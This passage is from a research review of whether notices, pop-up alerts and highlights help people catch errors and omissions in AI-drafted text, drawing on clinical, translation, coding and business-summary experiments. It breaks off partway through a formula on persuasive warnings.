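Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a table of information taken from ten documents. They planted 39 errors in the table, including swapped columns and swapped rows. The model found 2 of the errors and missed every swap. It also cited page numbers to support entries that were in the wrong cells. This was a single trial in which the model had to check several long documents at once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model.

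Newer models can still miss misplaced labels. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human reviewer found four errors in how cancer papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of them, a miscalculated percentage, but missed a wrong category label in a table. It also found three errors that the human had missed.

A warning system can catch a value taken from the wrong place in a table by checking its location as well as the value itself. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) instructs its checker to confirm first that a value exists in the table and then that it belongs to the right entity, row or column. When the record has labelled fields, ordinary software can do this without a language model.

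### Omissions

An omission leaves no text to flag. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can leave out something essential even when every statement in it is supported. Their detector changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely the unchanged summary becomes. A large drop suggests that the summary covers that fact, but someone still has to choose which facts to test.

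That choice is difficult even for doctors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) audited 50 discharge notes drafted for an emergency department in Seoul by a version of Llama3-8B that they had trained on the hospital's own cases. They found six omissions and one invention, which described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Six physicians edited the draft containing the invention, and all except the least experienced removed it.

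To assess the omissions, Song and colleagues looked at the notes that the same six physicians had written by hand for those cases. In 21 of 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item as the AI, and the researchers concluded that the missing items were probably not critical to safety. But the other 15 notes did include the item, so physicians disagreed about what belonged in a note. The comparison also doesn't show whether the physicians restored the missing items when they edited the AI's drafts.

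In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used 3,500 past hospital admissions to train a model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. A language model then checks a new summary against the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and the system flags those the summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of these flags on summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% as meaningful omissions, compared with 33.2% when GPT-5-mini chose what was important. Both confirmed only 28.4% and 6.8% respectively. The study did not measure recall, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission.

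Lin's system found an average of 5.6 confirmed omissions per summary, whereas the Seoul audit found six in 50 notes. Hospital stays are longer and more complicated than emergency visits, but the size of the gap also suggests that the number of omissions depends on how hard someone looks and what they count as an omission. Lin and colleagues also cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five hallucinations. A detector that checks only the statements in a draft could have flagged at most the five hallucinations.

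Language models are much worse at detecting what is missing than what is wrong. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models checked lists of acceptable answers to a vocabulary task. Qwen2.5-7B and 14B detected 71% and 86% of wrong entries, but only 10% and 15% of missing ones. The 72B version found 37.5% of the missing entries, but also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every list that was already complete.

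Frontier models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The first errors Litvak planted were so easy to find that he had to make the test harder, partly by deleting text. He deleted one paper's statement that it had reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

Omissions are easier to find when the surrounding structure shows what should be there. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) includes a small spreadsheet with 12 planted errors, some of them profit formulas that left out fixed costs. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, but several other models missed the incomplete formulas. An organisation can add structure by giving essential information its own required field, so that a simple rule can flag when it is missing.

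### Wrong judgement

A reply can agree with every fact in the record and still give bad advice. Such errors are hard to measure because a test needs a definite right answer. For this reason, Zubeldia and colleagues leave out questions such as a paper's significance and novelty.

Alharbi's study offers some indirect evidence. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected group of papers an average score of 3.4 and the clearly accepted group 6.8. The two models, reading only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. A warning based on the models' scores could hardly have separated weak papers from strong ones.

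More context helps a system find errors of reasoning. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested a system that keeps a running summary as it reads a paper. The system found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single pass did, but hardly any more of the surface errors in mathematics.

Some judgements become easier to check once experts have written them down. The cardiology guidelines grade each recommendation, so the cardiology checker could flag advice that was too strong. A clinic that lists the symptoms requiring a same-day appointment could similarly flag a reply that tells a patient with one of those symptoms to wait a week.

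## Is a general reminder enough, or must the warning interrupt?

A general notice needs no detector, so in principle it could help with the omissions and poor judgements that detectors rarely find. It is also easy to add, because a developer only has to put a line above the output. In experiments, though, its effect has ranged from none to cutting the number of AI errors people accept by more than half. Warnings that interrupt people's work have done better than a notice shown once, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the interruption.

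An organisation that wants a notice will usually have to add it to the interface, because models rarely include one in their answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tested successive generations of language models on medical questions. The share of answers containing a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025.

### One notice before the work starts

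Vicente and Matute asked people to imagine that they were clinicians diagnosing a rare, fictional disease. Each screen showed a tissue sample of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A label above the sample gave a fictional AI's recommendation, "positive" or "negative". The AI was right on 50 of 60 samples, and its ten mistakes were all on samples with one particular 60–40 split of the colours.

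The three experiments varied what people read before they started. The last column covers only the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of the recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | 20% of the recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can help to reduce human error | about 30% |
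| 2 | The same, plus a warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 17% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI can help to reduce human error | 35% |
| 3 | The same, plus the warning | 32% |
| 3 | The same, plus the warning, but with the AI switched off | 4% |

In Experiment 1, students who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time had a catch rate of 87%, compared with 71% for students who read nothing about its accuracy. The difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted work. Students who hadn't read the error rate followed more wrong recommendations as the session went on, while the others stayed about as careful as they were at the start. The notice seems to have stopped trust from growing, which would be valuable in a clinic where months of good drafts make people less careful.

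Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. But the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not significant, so this advice rests on a trend. The overall result is also a little fragile, because the difference between the three groups just missed significance (p = 0.068) when the analysis accounted for which colour stood for disease.

Experiment 2 replaced the percentage with a general warning on a separate screen. The warning cut errors from about 30% to 17%. The type of mistake the AI made had no significant effect in this experiment or in Experiment 3, although the drop in Experiment 2 looked larger for false positives, where the AI called a healthy patient ill (35% to 15%), than for false negatives (24% to 19%). The unwarned group had read only a sentence praising AI, which may have made the warning look more effective than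 it would have compared with a blank screen.

In Experiment 3, which repeated the test, the warning had almost no benefit while people were receiving AI recommendations. People who had read the warning made 32% of the possible errors, and people who hadn't made 35%. Without AI recommendations, people got 4% of the same samples wrong. The AI had therefore raised the unwarned group's error rate by 31 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by three points.

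The same message had worked much better in Experiment 2, and chance may explain most of the difference. The fairest single estimate from this task is probably the average of the two experiments, weighted by group size. That gives error rates of 24% with the warning and 32% without it, or about a quarter fewer accepted errors.

The warning may also have had a lasting effect. When the AI was switched off in Experiment 3, the unwarned group still misclassified 24% of these samples, compared with 15% of the warned group and 6% of the people who had never seen a recommendation. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helps protect people from picking up an AI's bias. However, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant; only the gap between 24% and 6% was.

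At least the notice did no visible harm in Experiment 1. The groups did equally well on samples where the AI was right, so the students who had read about its errors weren't simply rejecting more of its recommendations. By contrast, the sceptical crowd workers in Beck's experiment caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

These results apply only partly to pre-submission warnings. People read the notice once and then made 60 decisions, so it worked more like a briefing than a last-minute reminder. A notice next to the send button would be fresher in a clinician's mind, but they would also see it hundreds of times.

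The AI's errors were also unusually easy to see. Reviewers could check a sample at a glance, without opening a record or knowing specialist rules. A general notice can prompt people to check, but it doesn't help them recognise errors, and they needed hardly any such help in this task. If the notice's effect is unreliable here, it is unlikely to be large for a misapplied accounting rule, which most crowd workers missed even with the rules on the screen.

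### The same notice beside every answer

Other experiments have kept the notice in view while people judged each answer. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: one correct, one with a subtle invention and one with a blatant invention. For example, when asked what colour the sun looks from space, the model wrote white (correct), pale violet (subtle) and neon green (blatant). Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. About half of these people saw a line with every answer saying that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

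| Answer | Average rating without the notice | Average rating with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor invention | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major invention | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The notice lowered ratings of the wrong answers but not of the correct ones. This is better than general suspicion, which would have lowered both. But the change was small, and it was smallest for minor inventions, where people most needed help. Even with the notice, the average rating for these stayed above the midpoint of the scale, so people still leaned towards believing them.

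Rating an answer is also different from deciding what to do with it. Before rating each answer, participants could like, dislike or share it, and sharing is the closest of these to sending a draft. The notice led to more dislikes of wrong answers but had no detectable effect on sharing. Participants also got a question about accuracy after every answer, which is itself a strong reminder to think about accuracy, and one that a clinician working through an inbox doesn't get.

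A trial with medical students found that a general reminder had no effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. Half of the students saw a prominent notice with the feedback: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They switched in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for students who didn't see it.

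The students were already reluctant to follow the advice, so there was little room for the notice to increase their reluctance. Unlike most people reviewing a draft, they had also formed their own view first. Because the cases had no single right answer, the trial measured how willing students were to change their minds, not how many errors they accepted. Its estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the notice halving the odds of a switch or more than doubling them. The trial is good evidence that a familiar one-line notice doesn't transform behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

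In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this kind of research for organisations that offer chatbots to customers, patients or staff. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning, and one of those is the trial with medical students. The review omits the experiments by Nahar and by Vicente and Matute, which both found some benefit, so its conclusion may be slightly too harsh.

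The other two studies help explain why notices disappoint. In an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), 400 people received advice from a language model while answering logic questions and estimating quantities from images. One of the three measures tested was a permanent disclaimer. According to Blanchard and colleagues, all three reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that warning people about AI as a source of information lowered their trust in AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

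Outside the laboratory, Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026, even though courts had been punishing lawyers for invented citations since 2023. These cases show that awareness doesn't prevent every error, but we can't tell from them how many errors it does prevent, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers corrected in time.

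### Knowing that the machine can be wrong

Most people already know what a general notice tells them. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who had read nothing about accuracy later guessed that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, slightly above the true figure of 17%. They still followed more of its mistakes than anyone else in the experiment.

The same thing happened with much older technology. In the first study in *Automation*, 80 undergraduates flew a simulated plane, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of them. It also failed to announce six other events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4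 of these, while those without it missed 0.2.

Excessive faith in the aid can't explain this, because the students put its reliability at about 82% when it was right 94% of the time. The aid still helped them respond correctly to more events overall. But they had no reason to check at the particular moments when it failed, and a statement at the start of the session couldn't give them one.

Longer training has the same limitation for omission errors, in which people miss an unannounced event. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that training focused on automation bias and the mistakes it leads to reduced only commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error.

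This split makes sense because a trained person can doubt a wrong instruction when they see it, but can catch a missing one only by checking everything all the time, which defeats the purpose of having an aid. A general notice on a drafted reply probably has the same weakness. It might make a clinician look twice at "10 mg", but it is unlikely to help them notice that an instruction to stop another drug is missing. The notice's theoretical advantage over a detector is that it covers every kind of error, but this may be worth little for omissions.

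Training doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians could consult GPT-4o on six fictitious cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound ones. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done worse without it.

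A more promising use of the same space is to say what the AI tends to get wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who gave people short descriptions of the situations in which an AI tended to fail. The descriptions helped people detect errors and use the AI better in three kinds of task. In the clinic, the line above each draft could read "Check doses against the medication list" instead of "AI-generated, may contain mistakes". This would still need no detector, but someone would have to audit old drafts to find the common mistakes.

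### Stopping people while they work

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of a one-off notice, a constant reminder and an interruption in *Are You Sure?*. They recruited 303 people online to do realistic tasks, such as writing a cover letter, choosing between job candidates or arranging a trip, with AI agents running on GPT-4o. Each person did three of nine tasks, and the researchers had tampered with the agent's output in all of them. Afterwards, people answered neutral questions about whether anything had seemed unusual, and both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing.

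| Warning | When people saw it | Noticed a problem | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | Once, at the start | 8.6% | 183 |
| Persistent reminder | With every response from the agent | 20.0% | 60 |
| Interruptive alert | In a pop-up, when output looked suspicious | 25.0% | 60 |

The static notice did worse than the other two warnings, and only 24% of the people who had it remembered seeing it. One explained that they had been "more focused on solving problems". The study had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether a static notice is better than nothing.

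The group sizes, which come from the paper's tables, are unequal, but the paper's text describes three balanced groups of about 100. The overall noticing rate that Li and colleagues report, 14.1%, fits only the unequal sizes. If participants weren't randomly assigned, the groups may have differed in ways other than the warning.

Most of the improvement came without interrupting people. Going from a notice at the start to a reminder with every response raised the share of problems people noticed by 11 points, and going from the reminder to an alert that interrupts added five. With 60 people doing three tasks each, five points is nine more problems noticed out of 180, which could easily be chance.

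Unlike the reminder, the alert both interrupted people's work and signaled when to look, because it appeared only when something was suspicious. Li and colleagues did not test a pop-up at random moments, which would have isolated the effect of interruption, or a silent marker on suspicious output, which would have isolated the effect of timing. Some people who reported something unusual may also not have found it themselves, since the alert had just indicated that something was wrong.

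The alert looks better on a stricter measure, the share of people who could correctly describe the problem, which was 2.7% with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert. The alert therefore helped some people identify the problem rather than just making them vaguely uneasy, but more than four in five still couldn't say what had gone wrong. The study didn't count how many people then repaired the output, so these figures aren't catch rates.

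The alert's effect varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Noticed with the static notice | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Arranging a trip | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A person can read over a letter or open a search result in moments, but has to compare many details to check a travel plan or tell whether an email is genuine. Catch rates without the alert followed the same pattern. Li's evidence is suggestive at best, because only about 20 people saw the alert in each task and the tasks differed in other ways.

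Li and colleagues found that some people who missed the problem trusted the system more afterwards, particularly when they had seen the reminder or the alert, which they took as evidence of careful design. One IT professional who had noticed nothing wrong said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people who saw the alert, those who missed the problem also rated the system more pleasant to use than those who noticed it (4.6 out of 5 against 4.0). A warning that someone reads but doesn't act on may therefore make them less careful with the next output, though the study was too short to test this.

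### When an interruption is worth it

For the clinic, these results suggest that a general notice is worth having but isn't enough on its own. Without warnings, 30 of the 50 wrong drafts got past review. If a notice cut that by a quarter, the average reduction in Vicente and Matute's last two experiments, about 22 would get past. If it did only as well as in their third experiment, 27 would. The flags in the worked example reduced the number to 16. These estimates for the notice are probably generous, because comparing a dose with a record takes longer than judging which of two colours is more common.

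Turning the general notice into a pop-up would be a poor way to strengthen it. The clinician would have to dismiss 1,000 pop-ups to be warned about 50 errors, and people stop reading alerts they see over and over. An alert tied to the example's detector would interrupt 130 times and be right 35 times. The other 95 alerts would be false alarms, but each interruption would at least give the clinician some information.

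Interrupting is most justified when a detector can find the error and a person can confirm it in seconds. If the draft gives a dose of 10 mg and the record lists 5 mg, a pop-up can show both numbers, and the clinician can resolve the discrepancy without opening another screen. A pop-up helps less when the draft advises waiting a week. It can make the clinician pause, but deciding whether the case is urgent takes as much thought as before, even with a hard stop of the kind used in medical ordering. In Li's study, participants who saw an alert on the laborious tasks still missed 85% of the problems.

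## Does marking the suspect passage help?

In Li's study, most people who saw a pop-up at the right moment still couldn't say what was wrong. A flag on the suspect words shows them where to look. In the experiments where flags worked, they reduced the number of errors that got past readers by between a tenth and almost a half. Flags helped little when readers couldn't check the marked words, or when the marks only showed that the model had several acceptable words to choose from.

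### Professional translators

The closest test with working professionals comes from translation. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 professional translators. 24 of them corrected machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The other 18 helped make the highlights or graded the results. The machine translations came from NLLB 3.3B, a fairly small open model.

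Each translator worked with one of four versions of the text, so there were three people per version in each language:

- The plain version had no highlights.
- The human-made highlights marked words that at least two of three other translators had changed.
- A trained detector, XCOMET, marked likely errors after learning from errors that people had marked in other translations.
- The uncertainty-based highlights marked words whose probability varied most when the researchers reran the translation model with random parts of it switched off.

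The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as changed numbers, corrupted acronyms and a deleted "no".

| Highlights | Planted errors marked | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Human-made | 65% | 63% |
| Trained detector | 62% | 60% |
| Uncertainty-based | 100% | 60% |

Sarti and colleagues describe this as 16–20% more errors corrected, but the difference is 16–20 percentage points. In relative terms, translators with highlights corrected about 40% more of the planted errors and left about 30% fewer uncorrected.

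The highlights in the last row marked every planted error, so the catch rate there, 0.6, is a direct estimate of $d_1$, the catch rate for flagged errors. The clinic example assumed 0.8. With 0.6, 23 of the 50 wrong drafts would get past review instead of 16. Without warnings, 30 would. The rate may be low partly because these highlights covered between a sixth and a fifth of the text, so a mark was weak evidence of an error.

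Highlights helped most with wrong acronyms. Translators corrected these errors in only one of 24 chances without highlights, and in 29% to 46% with them, depending on the type of highlight. Acronyms are easy to check letter by letter against the original, but also easy to overlook. Highlights did not help with the deleted "no", which turned a finding of no significant differences into its opposite. Half of the translators corrected it without highlights, and a third to a half did with them. When a word is missing, a highlight can only mark the words around the gap. With six translators per version, though, a single translator can change the result for one error by 17 percentage points.

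The benefit is much harder to see in the translations as a whole. Other professionals graded a random sample of the text, and overall quality scores differed little between versions. The number of major errors they found, averaged over the three translators in each group, shows no consistent benefit either:

| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 |
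| Edited with human-made highlights | 6 | 32 |
| Edited with the trained detector | 28 | 30 |
| Edited with uncertainty-based highlights | 42 | 18 |

No type of highlight reduced major errors in both languages. Across the two languages combined, there were 38 major errors with human-made highlights, 43 with no highlights, and 58 and 60 with the two automatic types. These counts are noisy because each combination of language and highlight condition depends on three people's habits, but they are a good reason not to assume that a 30% reduction in planted errors carries over to errors a model makes itself. The planted errors were unambiguous, whereas translators often disagree about whether an ordinary phrase needs changing.

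Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". The results for planted errors suggest the highlights helped more than the translators realised. But highlights didn't make people consistently faster.

### Would the editor have changed it anyway?

An editor who changes a highlighted word might have changed it without the highlight. To account for this, Sarti and colleagues took the highlights shown to one group and checked whether a group that saw no highlights changed the same words. If they did, the detector had found something that editors would change anyway. Any extra editing by the group that saw the highlights is an estimate of the highlights' effect.

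The table shows how much of the text translators changed, as a range across the three types of highlight. The figures for unmarked text are calculated from ratios in the paper.

| | Marked text, highlights visible | Same text, highlights hidden | Unmarked text, highlights visible | Same text, highlights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 25–37% | 11–18% | 8–14% | 3–4% |
| Dutch | 20–26% | 22–28% | 6–8% | 11–12% |

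In both languages, translators who couldn't see the highlights still changed marked text more often than unmarked text, so the detectors were finding real candidates for editing. Italian translators who saw the highlights changed about twice as much of the marked text, but they also changed far more of the unmarked text. The highlights seem to have made them more willing to edit everything. Dutch translators who saw the highlights changed no more of the marked text than those who didn't, and they changed less of the unmarked text, as if they assumed it didn't need checking.

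Sarti and colleagues report that the contrast was consistent across translators and suggest that culture may explain it. A simpler explanation is differences between individual translators, because the comparison depends on three people per language who worked without highlights. One of the three Dutch translators changed 19% of the biomedical text and 32% of the social media text, while the fastest changed 2% and 7%. Replacing the first of these translators could have removed much of the contrast.

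The method also doesn't distinguish repairs from needless changes. The Italian translators who had uncertainty-based highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without highlights, yet the graders found more than twice as many major errors in their work.

### AI-written business summaries

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture on a task closer to everyday office work. According to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, a commentary by an Accenture executive (Chakraborty, 2024), the participants were 140 Accenture research professionals. Each had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries of company profiles. They started from ChatGPT drafts, could consult any source, and could keep as much of the drafts as they liked.

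One group saw plain text. The "medium friction" group saw possible falsehoods in orange and, below the draft, a list in blue of things requested in the prompt but missing from the draft. The "full friction" group saw all of this, plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt or known sources.

As MIT Sloan Management Review reports, people without highlights missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than people with them. If these are relative figures, highlighting cut the number of missed errors by 24% and 9%. The effect on omissions was much larger:

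| Highlighting | Omissions found | Extra time compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Errors and omissions | 54% | Not significant |
| Errors, omissions and correct text | 48% | 43% and 61% |

This is a striking result for a kind of error that is usually hard to detect. But an omission here meant something in the prompt that was missing from the draft, so the tool could check the draft against the prompt and show people exactly what to add. It could not have checked this way for a fact that nobody had thought to request.

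The purple highlights don't seem worth using. They added a lot of time, and people who saw them found no more omissions than those who didn't.

The researchers also left some planted errors unmarked to test whether people still paid attention to the rest of the text. The article gives no separate result for these errors, so we don't know whether people with highlights caught more or fewer of them. It also omits the number of errors, the actual catch rates for false statements, the size of each group, the version of ChatGPT and the number of false alarms. It doesn't specify whether the 31% and 10% are relative differences or percentage points.

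People made some of the highlights by hand, for a tool that didn't exist yet, so the experiment shows what fairly good flags can do rather than what an automatic detector would achieve. Like the translators, participants didn't notice much benefit. One of the researchers says in Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that participants were no more likely to report that the highlights had made them more accurate.

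### Unlikely words and words that need changing

The simplest automatic highlight marks words that the model gave a low probability. But a word can be unlikely either because it is wrong or because the model had many good alternatives.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared marking low-probability code with marking code that a person would probably need to change. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model from the early 2020s, with up to ten minutes for each. They worked once without marks, once with low-probability code marked, and once with marks from an "edit model". To build the edit model, the researchers had six other programmers fix each program, then marked any code that at least four of them had changed. Both methods marked about the same amount of code.

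| | No highlights | Low probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Marked code that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same code changed without highlights | – | 23% | 47% |

The study was small, so the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Programmers were significantly faster with the edit model's marks than with the low-probability marks, and the time limit probably made that difference look smaller than it was. The comparison in the last two rows is much the same as the one in the translation study. The edit model's marks prompted many changes that programmers wouldn't otherwise have made, whereas the low-probability marks hardly affected what they did.

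The low-probability marks often fell on the start of a new block of code or the name of a new variable. A programmer can call a variable almost anything, so any particular name is unlikely, but that doesn't make it wrong. One participant said these marks were "on stuff that it had gotten right".

This comparison favors the edit model because the model was based on people who had already fixed the same three programs. That made it closer to an answer key than to a detector that could work on new code. Even so, its marks didn't guarantee a full repair. In one program, deleting a marked zero was enough to pass the supplied tests but left a fault the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw that mark submitted the faulty version, about the same share as among those who didn't see it.

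Marking low-probability words can still be useful when only the right words are marked. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 120 people use a search tool built on GPT-3 to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. The tool coloured only the measurements in its answers, showing a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less.

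The tool was usually right in the first two comparisons. In the third, it tended to greatly understate one car's cargo space.

| Highlighting | Correct choice in the third comparison |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Low-confidence numbers in red | 53% |
| Red, plus high-confidence numbers in green | 58% |

The share of wrong choices therefore fell from 74% to between 42% and 47%, because people asked again. Among those whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlights made a useful follow-up query, compared with 2 of 19 without. In the second comparison, where the answer had been right, only 5 of 24 people with highlights did so.

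The restriction to numbers probably explains much of the contrast with code. A variable can have many good names, but a car has only one correct cargo space, so uncertainty about a number is more likely to be uncertainty about a fact. The researchers also set up favourable conditions. They chose a car the model was likely to be both wrong and unsure about, and they gave it the correct measurements for every later query, so a second try would usually give the right answer. If a model were confidently wrong, the error would not be marked in red, and the version with green highlights would mark it as reliable.

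Other methods measure uncertainty better than a single probability does. Before choosing their highlights, Sarti and colleagues scored several methods on how well each picked out the words that translators had changed, with 1 as a perfect score. Plain word probabilities scored about 0.1. The rerun method scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, better than the trained detector's 0.16 and 0.19. An individual translator scored about 0.54, far above all the automatic methods.

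### Marks that readers can't check

Marking a passage only prompts readers to check it, so it helps little if they can't. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested highlights on low-probability words in the same 400-person experiment as the disclaimer described in the previous section. People answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. Half of the advice was wrong. Strong red marked words with a probability below about 37%, and lighter pink marked the rest of those below about 61%.

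| When the advice differed from the person's first answer | No highlights | Highlights | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 44% | 62% | 56% |
| Followed right advice | 66% | 52% | 71% |

Highlights made people much better at rejecting wrong advice, but also seem to have made them reject more of the right advice. The second change could be due to chance. If it is real, by these figures the highlights would do more good than harm only if the AI was wrong in at least 44% of the disagreements. Few organisations would use an AI that was wrong so often. The plain disclaimer did better overall, although only on these questions.

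In a second task, people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Highlights made them less willing to adopt good advice completely and did not clearly improve their estimates. They also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the version without highlights. Marking an improbable word doesn't show which step of an argument is wrong or how many beans are hidden from view.

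In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of Covid-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, first without help and then with one of four aids. Half of the translations contained errors that made them unsafe. One aid highlighted possible errors using XCOMET, the detector Sarti and colleagues used with professionals.

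Highlighting was the only aid that didn't significantly improve people's decisions. Those who used it made the right choice 65% of the time, compared with 77% for the best aid, which let people compare answers in English. In about a quarter of cases, they started with the wrong decision and stuck to it after seeing the highlights. They also found highlights the most mentally demanding aid. Unlike professional translators, these readers couldn't judge whether a marked Spanish word was right, so they could only count the marks and guess how much they mattered.

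Studies that measure trust can't settle whether marks help people catch errors. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had rated a faulty answer as accurate trusted the model less after seeing the answer's errors highlighted, but the researchers had written both the answer and the scores by hand. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 people, but they put confidence and source labels on whole answers instead of marking passages. The labels slightly changed what people thought of an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

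### Where a mark is worth adding

Marking works best when the error is in the marked words and the reviewer can quickly check them against something reliable. Wrong acronyms and car measurements meet both conditions. So do the missing items in the business summaries, because the tool turned each omission into a line of text that people could act on. A flawed argument doesn't, because the reviewer has to redo the reasoning to find out whether the mark is right.

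In the clinic, it is therefore better to mark the wrong dose than the advice to wait a week, just as it was with the pop-up. A detector based on word probabilities should mark doses, dates and names, but not the wording of the greeting. It is hard to justify also marking text that looks correct, since doing so added little or nothing in the search and business experiments.

The catch rate on flagged doses could be well above the translators' 60%. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students avoided the unsafe drug in about 92% of cases when a correct alert appeared, though the alert also described the problem. If clinicians did as well, about 12 of the 50 wrong drafts would get past review, instead of 23 at the translators' rate.

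## Should the warning give a verdict, reasons or evidence?

The alerts that worked well for Lyell's medical students also described the problem with the drug. A designer who adds words to a flag can choose between a verdict, reasons and evidence. In the clinic, a verdict would be "This dose is wrong", and reasons would explain why. Evidence would be what a clinician needs to check the dose, such as the 5 mg entry in the medication list.

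In the most detailed experiment on this choice, evidence alone helped people when an AI checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Verdicts with reasons helped more when the checker was right, but misled people when it was wrong. But the advantage of evidence disappeared once people had practised. In other studies, people finished sooner when checks were easier, but did not clearly catch more errors.

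### Why a persuasive warning can be dangerous

Suppose the patient's doctor raised the dose to 10 mg last week, and nobody has updated the medication list. The 10 mg dose in the draft is correct, but the detector flags it because it doesn't match the list. A language model then writes the warning: "This dose is wrong. The patient takes 5 mg a day, and doubling it could cause dizziness and falls." The clinician changes the dose to 5 mg, so the patient gets the wrong dose because of the warning.

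The medical reasoning in this warning is sound, but it starts from an outdated fact. A model can write equally fluent reasons for a false alarm and a real error, so fluency doesn't help a clinician tell them apart. A second model may not help much either. In the cardiology audit described earlier, a stronger model agreed with almost half of the first checker's incorrect flags. If the warning instead showed "Medication list, last updated in March: 5 mg", the clinician could at least see that the entry was old.

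Whether persuasion does more good than harm depends on how often the detector is right. Suppose a warning raises the reviewer's chance of a correct decision by $g$ when the detector is right and lowers it by $h$ when the detector is wrong. If the detector is right with probability $q$, the average change is

$$q g - (1 - q) h,$$

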